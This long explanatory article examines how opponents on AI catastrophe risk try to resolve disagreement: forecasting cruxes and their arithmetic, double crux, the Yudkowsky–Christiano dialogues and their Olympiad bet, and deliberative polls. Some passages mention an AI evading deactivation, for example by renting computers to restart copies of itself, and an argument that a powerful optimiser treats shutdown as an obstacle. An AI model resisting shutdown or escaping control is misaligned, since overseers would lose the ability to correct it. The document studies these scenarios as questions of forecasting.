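The bottom row is surprising, because people often treat fast economic growth as a sign that AI is becoming dangerous. Most participants thought 4% growth was too ordinary, or too weakly related to AI risk, to change their minds. Questions about compulsory testing of AI models and about AI becoming a partisan issue also had no effect on the median person in either group.

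For both groups, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would take notice if superforecasters became worried, and the worried group would take notice if alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems do what people intend) became less worried. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers entirely. One sceptic said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me." This need not be tribal, because a change of mind is a stronger sign of good evidence when you trust the person's reasoning.

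Otherwise, much of the evidence that would change one group's views would not change the other's. The worried group cared most about progress on alignment, war between major powers and signs of dangerous abilities in AI. The sceptics cared about whether anyone would invent technology capable of killing everybody, and whether an AI would swing an election by itself or seek power so blatantly that its developers had to shut it down.

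### When a crux can narrow a gap

The first question in the table was the best at narrowing disagreement. It covers METR, a group then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and any similar project. The institute paired every sceptic with every worried participant, and this question was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the best crux from eight weeks of work with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the testers find those abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap grows to 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael falls to 19.4%, Blake barely moves, and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. Weighting the two cases by their likelihood, Rosenberg and colleagues expect a gap of 21.48 points,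 about one point smaller than the original.

Some of this is unavoidable. Let *w* be the worried person's probability of catastrophe today, *w*₁ their probability if the crux event happens and *w*₀ their probability if it doesn't. Let *s*, *s*₁ and *s*₀ be the same for the sceptic. Suppose both think the event has probability *q*. If each is consistent, then

*w* = *q* × *w*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *w*₀, and *s* = *q* × *s*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *s*₀.

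As long as the worried person stays the more worried of the two in both cases, the gap they should expect after the event resolves is

*q* × (*w*₁ − *s*₁) + (1 − *q*) × (*w*₀ − *s*₀).

Multiplying this out gives *w* from the terms in *w* and *s* from the terms in *s*, so the expected gap is *w* − *s*, the same as today. If the gap would shrink in one case, it would grow in the other by just enough to keep the average the same. If the sceptic would become the more worried of the two in one case, the expected size of the gap is larger than today's, because the formula counts that reversed gap as negative.

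So if two people disagree about the chance of catastrophe but give the same odds on another question, the answer to that question can't be expected to bring them closer, however much it matters to both of them.

In an invented example, a worried person thinks an event is 40% likely, and a sceptic thinks it is 10% likely.

| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 25% | 1% | 24 |
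| If the event happens | 34% | 5.5% | 28.5 |
| If it does not | 19% | 0.5% | 18.5 |

Both people's forecasts are consistent, since 0.4 × 34 + 0.6 × 19 = 25 and 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. Someone who gives the event a 25% chance, halfway between their estimates, should expect a gap of 0.25 × 28.5 + 0.75 × 18.5 = 21 points, three fewer than today.

The two people would explain those three points differently. The worried person expects their own estimate to stay at 25% on average, as it must, and the sceptic's to rise to 2.5%. The sceptic expects their own estimate to stay at 1% on average and the worried person's to fall to 20.5%. Both expect the gap to narrow because each expects the other to be surprised.

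The expected gap also depends on which of them thinks the event is more likely. It narrows in this example because the worried person thinks the alarming event is likelier than the sceptic does. It widens if the worried person is more hopeful about some piece of good news, as happened with the question about alignment researchers. Riley, a worried participant at 30%, gave a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. Riley would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, thought the event only 1% likely and would keep the same forecast either way. On a compromise between their odds, the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

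Low estimates also limit cruxes, because a confident sceptic has to consider any persuasive evidence very unlikely to appear. Tom, whose estimate is 0.1%, can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise it to 1%, because that possibility alone would then account for more than his whole 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, he can give at most a 0.4% chance to anything that would raise it to Nadia's 25%.

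### How the institute measures disagreement

Percentage points obscure how far apart small probabilities are, so the institute measures disagreement with logarithmic scores, which are based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It calculates how much Alice could expect to improve her score by switching to Bob's forecast if he is right, and how much Bob could expect to improve his by switching to Alice's if she is right. The two amounts add up to the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds.

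The institute calls a crux's effect on this quantity its "value of discrimination", which is the disagreement today minus the disagreement expected after the question resolves. A positive value means the question should bring people together. For the chance of the event, the calculation uses the geometric mean of the pair's odds as a compromise. Blake thought the testers' finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, so the compromise is 22.17%.

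By this measure, the METR question removes 5.35% of Blake and Yael's disagreement. The figure of 21.48 points appears to be 22.7 reduced by that percentage. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, so the best crux would narrow the gap by 1 point rather than 1.2.

The choice of measure can matter more than this. In the invented example, the pair's odds differ by a factor of 33 today. The factor falls to about 9 if the event happens and rises to about 47 if it doesn't. The two therefore move closer in odds if the event happens, but in percentage points if it doesn't. The institute's measure combines odds and percentage points, and disagreement falls in both cases. Like the simple gap, though, it can't be expected to fall if both people give the event the same probability. Anyone could rank the questions by a different measure using the Forecasting Research Institute's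 *adversarial-collab*, an online collection of the project's code and forecasts under participants' aliases.

The institute also scored how informative each question was to each participant, compared with an oracle that would reveal whether the catastrophe would happen. The best question was 5.3% as informative as the oracle for the median worried participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. Most of the disagreement about 2100 thus does not depend on any single thing people will learn by 2030. People might learn more from several events together, but the institute did not ask for forecasts that combined them.

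### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed that powerful AI is likely to arrive by 2100. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work.

They disagreed about when AI would then displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median estimate was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen. To explain the delay, sceptics argued that many important tasks would still need a person, that robots would lag behind software, and that governments or companies might decide not to use the most powerful systems. They gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the worried group's 4%.

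The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the worried group therefore gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The worried group placed nearly all the danger in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

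This comparison changes both the period and the definition of a bad outcome. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the groups' final forecasts were 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of about 170 to 1. Widening the definition but keeping the 2100 date cuts the ratio to about 5 to 1, though the gap grows from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period to a thousand years then cuts the gap to 10 points. The wider definition therefore accounts for most of the convergence in the ratio, while the longer period accounts for all of the convergence in percentage points.

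The two groups also worried about different things. The worried group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. Their estimates of extinction through people misusing AI were much closer (0.5% and 0.03%). The sceptics gave a slightly higher chance of a large fall in well-being through misuse than the worried group did (4% and 2%). Nearly all of the sceptics' 7.6% for this century must come from outcomes that most people survive.

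This is the strongest sign of convergence in the project, but the participants may have held these views all along. The survey revealed an agreement that did not show when they were asked only about existential catastrophe. This agreement can also matter for policy. One sceptic wrote that the response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, because both are "too damn high."

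### Different starting points

Some of the disagreement was about how to reason about the future. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate theories about it usually turn out wrong. The worried participants often started from the extinction of large mammals after cleverer humans arrived on their continents. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades, and the worried group applied it to the claim that people would live safely alongside machines cleverer than themselves.

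A worried participant called Teshi described the two habits as "default-success" and "default-failure". Under default success, catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, as in the five-step chain that gave Tom his 0.1%. Under default failure, survival requires several things to go right. Someone who gives each of five steps a 95% chance puts survival at only 77% and catastrophe at 23%, close to Nadia's figure. Both calculations multiply the probabilities of the steps, so the answer depends heavily on which outcome needs every step to happen. The sceptics left this argument out of their summary of their opponents, and its effect on the estimates makes that omission look more important.

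Rosenberg and colleagues have less evidence for this explanation than for the others, because they observed how people argued about AI and did not test whether the same people reason this way about other subjects. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that worried people might trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, which would be special pleading. Another thought the difference might come from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why history won't repeat itself, while a sceptic can point to the record. A third accepted this but thought it didn't help the worried side's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when a position requires them, and this one had failed to persuade a group of people with excellent forecasting records.

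The failure to persuade is evidence, but how strong it is depends on how the institute chose the participants. The sceptics had already been through four months of argument in the 2022 tournament and still gave a figure below 1%, so it isn't very surprising that another eight weeks did little to change their minds. The worried participants did not move much towards the superforecasters either, except for those reacting to the news.

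### Who took part, and what counted as a catastrophe

The project had only 11 people on each side. The institute picked them because they disagreed strongly, so the results can't show how an undecided person would have responded to the same discussions. Most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters, and the project hardly covered disagreement among AI researchers, such as the one between LeCun and Russell. People within a group also disagreed with one another. When the institute asked whether a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070 would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, ten people across the two groups said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said neither.

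Open Philanthropy's role is open to criticism. It paid for the project, its staff recommended or approved the worried group's experts and suggested reading for the sceptics, and its specialists held one of the question sessions. Panels of its researchers would also settle borderline cases in the definition of catastrophe. This could have skewed the project towards the worried side's best advocates, but it can't easily explain why the sceptics didn't change their views, since any pressure was towards more worry. It is a bigger problem for claims about worried people in general, because researchers who move in the same circles and read the same essays may all raise or lower their estimates for the same reasons.

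The definition of catastrophe leaves out some outcomes that many worried people fear most. A world in which AI takes permanent control but keeps a few billion people alive and productive would not count. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and that focusing on it was possibly misleading. The same reader could not tell whether AI displacing humans would include people deferring to AI advisers that faithfully serve them, or people gradually turning themselves into machines. If participants understood displacement differently, some of the 405-year gap between 2045 and 2450 may come from the wording.

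Another objection is to the use of probabilities. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that uncertainty about AI comes much more from ignorance than from chance. In its example, a six-sided die has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and a decision-maker may need both numbers. Some of the gap between 0.12% and 20% could come from sceptics reporting roughly the risk that the evidence establishes and worried people reporting the risk that it fails to rule out. But the forecasters were used to giving single probabilities, and their written reasons show that they also disagreed about the world.

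The conditional forecasts were less stable than the main ones. In a ten-minute version of one question, the median worried participant said that the risk of catastrophe would rise to 37% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After an hour's thought about a more carefully worded version, the median was 17%, so the same disaster now lowered the forecast instead of raising it. Presumably some people had decided that an early warning would lead governments to act. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also misjudge what would change their minds. The worried participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several revised theirs during the project because politicians had begun to take AI seriously.

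### The questions due in 2030

Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, so few have final answers yet. But one of the short questions, whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, already looks like a yes, because AI systems have solved famous open problems. The worried group had given this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. According to the participants' own forecasts, it should have barely changed their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The worried group's median was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't, and the sceptics' was 0.12% and 0.10%. If it did change their minds, their conditional forecasts were a poor guide to how they respond to new evidence.

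Rosenberg and colleagues' question about dangerous abilities may be hard to settle even once the evidence is available. It requires an AI to evade deactivation "in the wild". A LessWrong reader asked whether renting computers from several companies and restarting copies of itself would be enough, or whether the AI would have to break into secure computing centres. Breaking in is much harder, so the two readings could produce opposite answers from the same tests.

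The two kinds of forecaster have agreed more on narrower questions. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and domain experts had been "relatively aligned" so far on how AI affects the risk of biological and cyber attacks. Those risks are closer in time and resemble past events, so sceptics can reason about them in their usual way.

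If the testers report the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, the result will favour the worried group's picture of AI by 25 to 1, because that group's median forecast of such a report was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. If they don't, the result will favour the sceptics' picture by only about 1.3 to 1. The sceptics forecast that even after such a report, they would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at just 1%.

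## Double crux and written dialogues between opponents

Double crux, a method older than the 2023 adversarial collaboration, needs only two people and a sheet of paper, without the collaboration's moderators, hourly pay or staff to do the arithmetic. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught double crux at workshops on reasoning, and Duncan Sabien, who worked there, wrote its public explanation. Other opponents on AI have argued at length in writing without a set method. Their exchanges are best read as case reports, which show what can happen between particular people but not how often it does.

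### How double crux works

In double crux, two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about. They choose B so that the person who believes A would give it up if B were false, and the person who rejects A would accept it if B were true. However B turns out, one of them changes sides and they agree about A.

In CFAR's example, A is the claim that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is the claim that uniforms smooth over class differences by making it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another's clothes. B should be closer than A to something people can observe. If it isn't, the pair look for a C that B depends on, and so on until they reach something they can research. CFAR counts finding B as progress even before anyone settles whether B is true, because the two people now agree on what their dispute depends on,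 which is convergence in reasons.

CFAR's handbook gives five steps: find a disagreement, make it precise, look for double cruxes, check them by imagining each answer, and repeat. Suppose Nadia wants a law that requires outside testers to approve powerful AI models before release, and Tom opposes it. Their disagreement about the law is a better starting point than their figures of 25% and 0.1%, because CFAR advises people to argue about actions where they can.

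To make the disagreement precise, they agree that the law would cover the ten most powerful models each year, and that testers would have 30 days with each one and could block its release. Tom had been picturing a year's delay. Sometimes a dispute disappears at this step, and CFAR counts that as a success.

Next, each of them lists their cruxes alone, so that neither copies the other. Nadia writes that companies' own tests miss dangerous abilities, and Tom writes that companies already catch whatever outsiders would catch. Both cruxes depend on whether outside testers would find dangerous abilities the companies had missed, so the claim that they would is a candidate for B.

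They then imagine each answer. Tom pictures the testers finding such abilities in three of ten models, and decides he would support the law. Nadia pictures them finding nothing, and realises she would still want the law because of models nobody has built yet, so B is not a crux for her. They try again, and she offers a narrower claim, that if the testers found nothing, she would drop the law for now and settle for a yearly outside check. Now both of their positions on passing the law this year depend on B, and neither has to change their estimate of catastrophe. They could test B by giving an outside team ten models already on sale.

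The forecasters in the 2023 project looked for questions whose answers would shift a probability, but a double crux has to reverse a belief. Tom thinks it very unlikely that any discovery will raise his estimate to Nadia's, so they are much more likely to find a usable double crux about a law than about the chance of catastrophe.

### Practitioners, critics and a missing experiment

There appears to be no controlled study of double crux. Sabien's *Double Crux*, the handbook version, lists its status as "Preliminary/tentative", and CFAR asked readers of its public explanation to send in anecdotes from their own attempts. A defender on LessWrong answered a sceptical commenter by citing "my personal experience and the experience of CFAR as a rationality org". When others raised doubts, Sabien wrote that several instructors and experienced alumni had offered to hold double cruxes with sceptics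 and publish the records. At the time of writing, nobody had taken up the offer.

Dan, another member of CFAR, listed disputes he expected the method to suit, such as two founders disagreeing about where their company should put most of its effort, or two LessWrong members disagreeing about whether to revive the site or build a new one. The people in these disputes share a goal and have to decide together. Most people who disagree about AI catastrophe have no joint decision to make, and some don't trust each other's motives.

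CFAR also says that participants need to be able to think they might be wrong, assume good faith, believe that the question has a true answer, and be curious. It distinguishes a strong version, in which both people have agreed to use the method, from a weak one, in which only one person knows about it. It warns that an angry opponent may hear a request to discuss underlying reasons as a trap. A stranger who tries double crux in a thread would be using the weak version, usually in front of an audience.

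The main objection, made in *Contra double crux* (Lewis, 2017), is that reasonable people's views on complicated subjects usually rest on a balance of many considerations, so few of them have a crux, and far fewer pairs share one. Suppose someone undecided finds ten independent reasons for a view, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.3. Together they raise the odds to about 14:1, a probability of 93%. If one reason turns out to be worthless, the probability falls to 91%, and if it turns out to point the other way, to 89%. Five of the ten would have to reverse before the person was undecided again. And if one person in five had a crux on some subject, only about one pair in 25 would have one each, and those two cruxes would still have to match.

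CFAR partly concedes this. Its explanation mentions people who have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", and advises them to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best. This advice is sensible but doesn't give them a procedure.

Whether someone worried about AI can name a crux depends on the structure of their argument. If they think catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each of the five is a crux, because disproving any one would end the worry. If they think survival requires five things to go right, showing that one of them will go well still leaves four other ways to fail. They may then be sincerely unable to name a crux, and a sceptic could easily mistake this for evasion.

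Lewis also argues that the method's benefits come from its prerequisites, such as a collaborative attitude, and that good philosophers do better by other means. A commenter on CFAR's LessWrong post had similarly suggested that searching for a crux might help mainly by giving people something to do other than win. To separate these explanations, an experiment could randomly assign pairs who disagree either to double crux or to a conversation with the same coaching in humility and good faith but no mention of cruxes, and record their views before and after.

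### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly advanced AI would arrive, in an exchange of blog posts that thousands of people followed, as Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which each invention makes later ones possible over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve itself and far surpass human abilities very quickly.

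Neither man came round to the other's view, but the debate may have had a delayed effect on Yudkowsky. In a chat log from November 2021, he wrote that he had ended up "much too conservative" about how soon AI would advance and how early it would generalise, and he blamed this on arguing with Hanson. If his memory is right, the debate moved his forecasts in the wrong direction without persuading him. An argument that brings someone closer to their opponent succeeds only if the opponent was nearer the truth, although people usually count any such movement as a success.

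### Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano, 2021

From September to November 2021, Yudkowsky held a series of text conversations with other researchers. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the logs almost unedited. The conversations followed no set procedure, and other people joined in with questions.

Yudkowsky's dispute with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was about how hard it is to make a powerful AI safe. Yudkowsky thought that humanity would need an AI capable of a "pivotal act", one that stops any later AI from destroying the world. He argued that any such system must search through possible plans and pick those that score highest, which makes it very dangerous by default. His colleague Nate Soares compared the system to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target through fog and past mirrors. He argued that it needs ways to correct for obstacles,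 and that people trying to switch it off are another obstacle. Ngo doubted that this picture was very useful for making predictions. He expected narrower systems, trained on limited tasks, to become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research. MIRI's summary of these conversations lists each man's arguments and mentions no change of mind.

The dispute with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, was closer to the one with Hanson. Christiano argued for a "soft takeoff", in which companies steadily scale up existing technology and its effects grow predictably over decades. Yudkowsky argued for a "hard takeoff", in which the decisive advance comes as a surprise and quickly produces systems able to save or destroy the world.

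Yudkowsky made a clear concession on a side issue. On 3 November he brought up EfficientZero, a program that had learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. An earlier program, MuZero, had used 200 million frames, though it reached higher scores. If the result was real, he wrote, it looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". A better comparison put the improvement at about fourfold. Christiano replied that the two previous steps had been roughly fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold step was not unusual. Two days later Holden Karnofsky, who was also in the chat, asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn the point. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary. Later that month, after DeepMind had published similar results, he told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning events had fitted Christiano's forecast better than his own. As in the Facebook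 argument about coffee, a plain question from a third person helped.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had less success in understanding each other. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano gave too few concrete examples of what his view allowed and ruled out. Christiano told him, "I understand that you can't operate my model, and I've mostly given up". *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a reader's attempt to condense part of the logs, describes the participants as tending to talk past each other and having trouble finding cruxes. By contrast, the two sides in the 2023 collaboration could summarise each other's cases fairly well after eight weeks of paid effort.

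One possible crux they came across was Christiano's belief that a human brain in an elephant's body, given some time to adapt, would beat a real elephant in a fight without using tools. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether Christiano's whole position depended on it. The question bears on AI because Yudkowsky thought general intelligence brings little practical advantage until there is a great deal of it, so a very capable AI might appear with little warning. Christiano thought it pays off early, so useful and profitable systems would appear years before dangerous ones. He said that enough changes to his view of what AI is like would change his mind on the larger question. He considered asking zoologists about the elephant fight, but worried that some would be biased in favour of animals. Yudkowsky then had to leave for a call, and the log moves on to other topics.

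### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano wanted to settle the dispute with predictions and offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky named, preferably about AI. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to name a future event that Christiano would have strong opinions about. He also struggled to name one he had strong opinions about himself, because he thought the future mostly unpredictable. Someone who spreads probability over many outcomes gains a lot on the rare occasions when a surprise occurs, while someone who predicts steady progress gains a little each time it continues. Christiano therefore insisted on "some epistemic credit" whenever events were boring.

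Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on one question where their forecasts differed, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest and win gold at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8%, close to what the experts in the 2022 tournament later gave. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. They staked only their credibility. A gold would be 2 to 1 evidence in Yudkowsky's favor (16 ÷ 8), while no gold would be only about 1.1 to 1 evidence in Christiano's (92 ÷ 84).

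Christiano also wrote that a gold would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. To be consistent, he would have to lower his probability of a hard takeoff to about 28% if there was no gold, because 0.08 × 50 + 0.92 × 28.3 ≈ 30. Few people in the argument about AI have said in advance how much a particular event would change their views.

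In the logs and the comments under the bet, Yudkowsky and Christiano found little else to bet on. Yudkowsky had named three things that he thought likelier in Christiano's view of the world than in his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, companies spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years. He had misjudged Christiano on at least the first two. Christiano didn't expect there ever to be many such programmers, and he didn't expect such spending until after people had faced the main danger from AI. He was happy to bet on the third, but it was hard to design a bet that would pay Yudkowsky before the world ended.

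By 2025 the wording of the gold-medal question had caused disputes. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025". Traders on the betting site Manifold disagreed, under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano replied that only the 2025 contest now counted.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both reported systems that scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that the Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. Christiano accepted the result. His other forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, did better, since both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. That forecast gave him no advantage over Yudkowsky, who had not given a figure for it.

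Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the medal only realised an ability that models already seemed to have. That may be true given what people knew by the summer of 2025, but the bet compared forecasts from 2022, so the result still favours Yudkowsky 2 to 1. This is weak evidence on the main dispute. Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested his hunch about a field he had never worked in, and would reveal little about whether AI progress is generally smooth. When the bet came due, one commenter wrote that they had "lost track" of the views behind it.

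### What the authors of two rival forecasts agree on

Two works published in April 2025 gave opposite pictures of the future of AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a two-day CSET workshop in July, Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

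Carlini then brought the two groups together and wrote a first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply.

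| Point of agreement | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | *AI 2027* group: this may stop being true somewhat earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI within ten years would not be normal | *AI 2027* group: it will more likely than not arrive in that time. Kapoor and Narayanan: it needs slow feedback from real use |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Kapoor and Narayanan: people will still do many jobs better than AI for at least 50 years |
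| 4. AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI probably won't arrive before then | *AI 2027* group: such failures will probably end within ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan: it will take much longer |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | *AI 2027* group: something far more important will follow quickly |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people need other safeguards too | *AI 2027* group: the other safeguards will fail against strong AGI |
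| 7. Today's AI must not control critical systems | *AI 2027* group: this might change after rigorous proof of safety |
| 8. Transparency, outside audits and whistleblower protection help | None stated |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI | None stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| 11. A secret, very rapid advance in AI would be dangerous | *AI 2027* group: such an advance is likely. Kapoor and Narayanan: shortages of real-world data and other limits could prevent it |

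The last five points mostly concern policy. People who expect a revolution within ten years and people who expect decades of gradual change want the same audits and whistleblower protections. But these measures are fairly modest, and the statement doesn't cover harder choices, such as whether governments should ever stop companies from training a model.

The writers agree less closely on forecasts than the list suggests. For example, they all thought it "possible" that AI would match experts on the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but one person could call that possible at 10% and another at 80%. On strong AGI, the *AI 2027* group agreed "only barely", with median dates of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

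Those dates had moved closer to Kapoor and Narayanan's view, since the three medians in April had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. The group attributed the change to events and to improvements in its forecasting model. Discussion seems to have changed each side's beliefs about the other more than its beliefs about AI. The surprise at the workshop suggests that the participants had expected to disagree about the near future and had been wrong about each other.

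Kapoor and Narayanan's next full statement will be a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027, according to AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they renamed after their essay. The newsletter also explains why they think a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. However, according to a comment under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over, and people could argue for a long time about what "fairly general-purpose" means.

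In the joint statement, the writers promised to tackle this kind of vagueness. They said they were working together on metrics that would show early which of the two futures is coming, which in CFAR's terms means they were looking for a B.

### Who argues on the record

The people in these exchanges were unusually willing to keep going. Christiano and Yudkowsky continued after Christiano told Yudkowsky that his argument had gone "totally off the rails". The joint statement was even easier to produce, because Carlini invited people who had already talked to one another and let them revise the text until nobody objected. Pairs who gave up in anger would not have published anything, so the published cases probably make such conversations look more productive than they usually are.

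The dialogues also cover only part of the dispute. Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano all worked on making AI safe and took the danger seriously. Hanson, Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical, but each has spent a lot of time on the subject. People who dismiss the risks entirely, like the superforecasters who declined to join the 2022 tournament, are even less likely to spend weeks on a written exchange with Yudkowsky.

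## Deliberative polls and audience surveys on AI

Nearly everyone in the forecasting projects and written dialogues started with firm views on AI, which most people don't have. A deliberative poll is a way of finding out what a cross-section of the public would think if people had the time and information to consider a subject properly. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). He now directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, which has run several polls on AI.

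### What happens in a deliberative poll

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, describe how a poll works on Stanford's online platform:

1. Polling firms recruit a sample that represents the population, and the organisers pay people for their time. They assign them at random either to deliberate or to join a control group.
2. Everyone answers a first survey, marking their opinion of each proposal on a scale from 0 to 10 or choosing "no opinion".
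3. The deliberators read briefing material that gives the arguments for and against each proposal.
4. They discuss the proposals in randomly formed groups of about 5 to 12 people. Software manages the queue of speakers and gives each person up to 45 seconds a turn.
5. Each group writes and ranks questions, which a panel of experts answers in a session for everyone.
6. Everyone, including the control group, answers the survey again.

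Several of these steps address problems with threads. People can't choose to talk only to allies, nobody can post ten times as often as everyone else, and the last survey records each person's final opinion.

### Why the control group matters

The control group answers both surveys but does not deliberate. Without it, the organisers could not separate the effect of deliberating from that of anything else that happened between the surveys. If a poll on AI had begun just before the release of ChatGPT and ended just after it, opinions would probably have moved even without deliberation. The 2023 adversarial collaboration had this problem because it had no comparison group.

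Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, used difference-in-differences for a poll on chatbots. This method subtracts the change among controls from the change among deliberators. If average support for a proposal rose from 5.0 to 6.0 among deliberators and from 5.0 to 5.4 among controls, the estimated effect of deliberation would be 0.6 points.

People also answer differently the second time simply because they have been asked before. In 2022 Stanford and Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a deliberative poll about harassment in virtual reality with 6,342 people in 32 countries and 6,101 controls. Goyal and colleagues measured the spread of answers by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The spread shrank on 43 of 71 questions among deliberators and on 69 among controls, who had not discussed the topic with anyone. Compared with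 surveying people twice without discussion, deliberation in this poll tended to preserve disagreement.

A control group can't show whether the briefing, the discussion or the experts changed people's answers, and it doesn't help much if it is small. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on laws for AI that the lab held in October 2025. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 273 controls, plus 52 participants from Colorado and 67 controls there. If the changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of about three points out of ten, a difference of up to half a point between the national groups could easily be chance. In Colorado, a difference of up to about one point could be chance, so the state poll could detect only large shifts.

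The poll was about the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people. Participants discussed the use of this software in workplaces, health care and housing, along with consumers' rights and the legal duties of the companies that build and use it. The act does not cover generative AI, and the poll dealt with a kind of harm that already happens.

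### What the AI polls asked and found

The largest deliberative poll on generative AI was Meta's second Community Forum, in October 2023. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in 166 small groups, with a control group in each country. The organisers asked participants which sources chatbots should draw on, whether they should use a person's past conversations or online activity, whether they should seem human, and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them.

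Participants viewed AI's impact more positively after the forum, particularly those who had known little about AI. The attitudes of people who used AI and people who didn't also converged, though these were general attitudes to AI, not estimates of danger.

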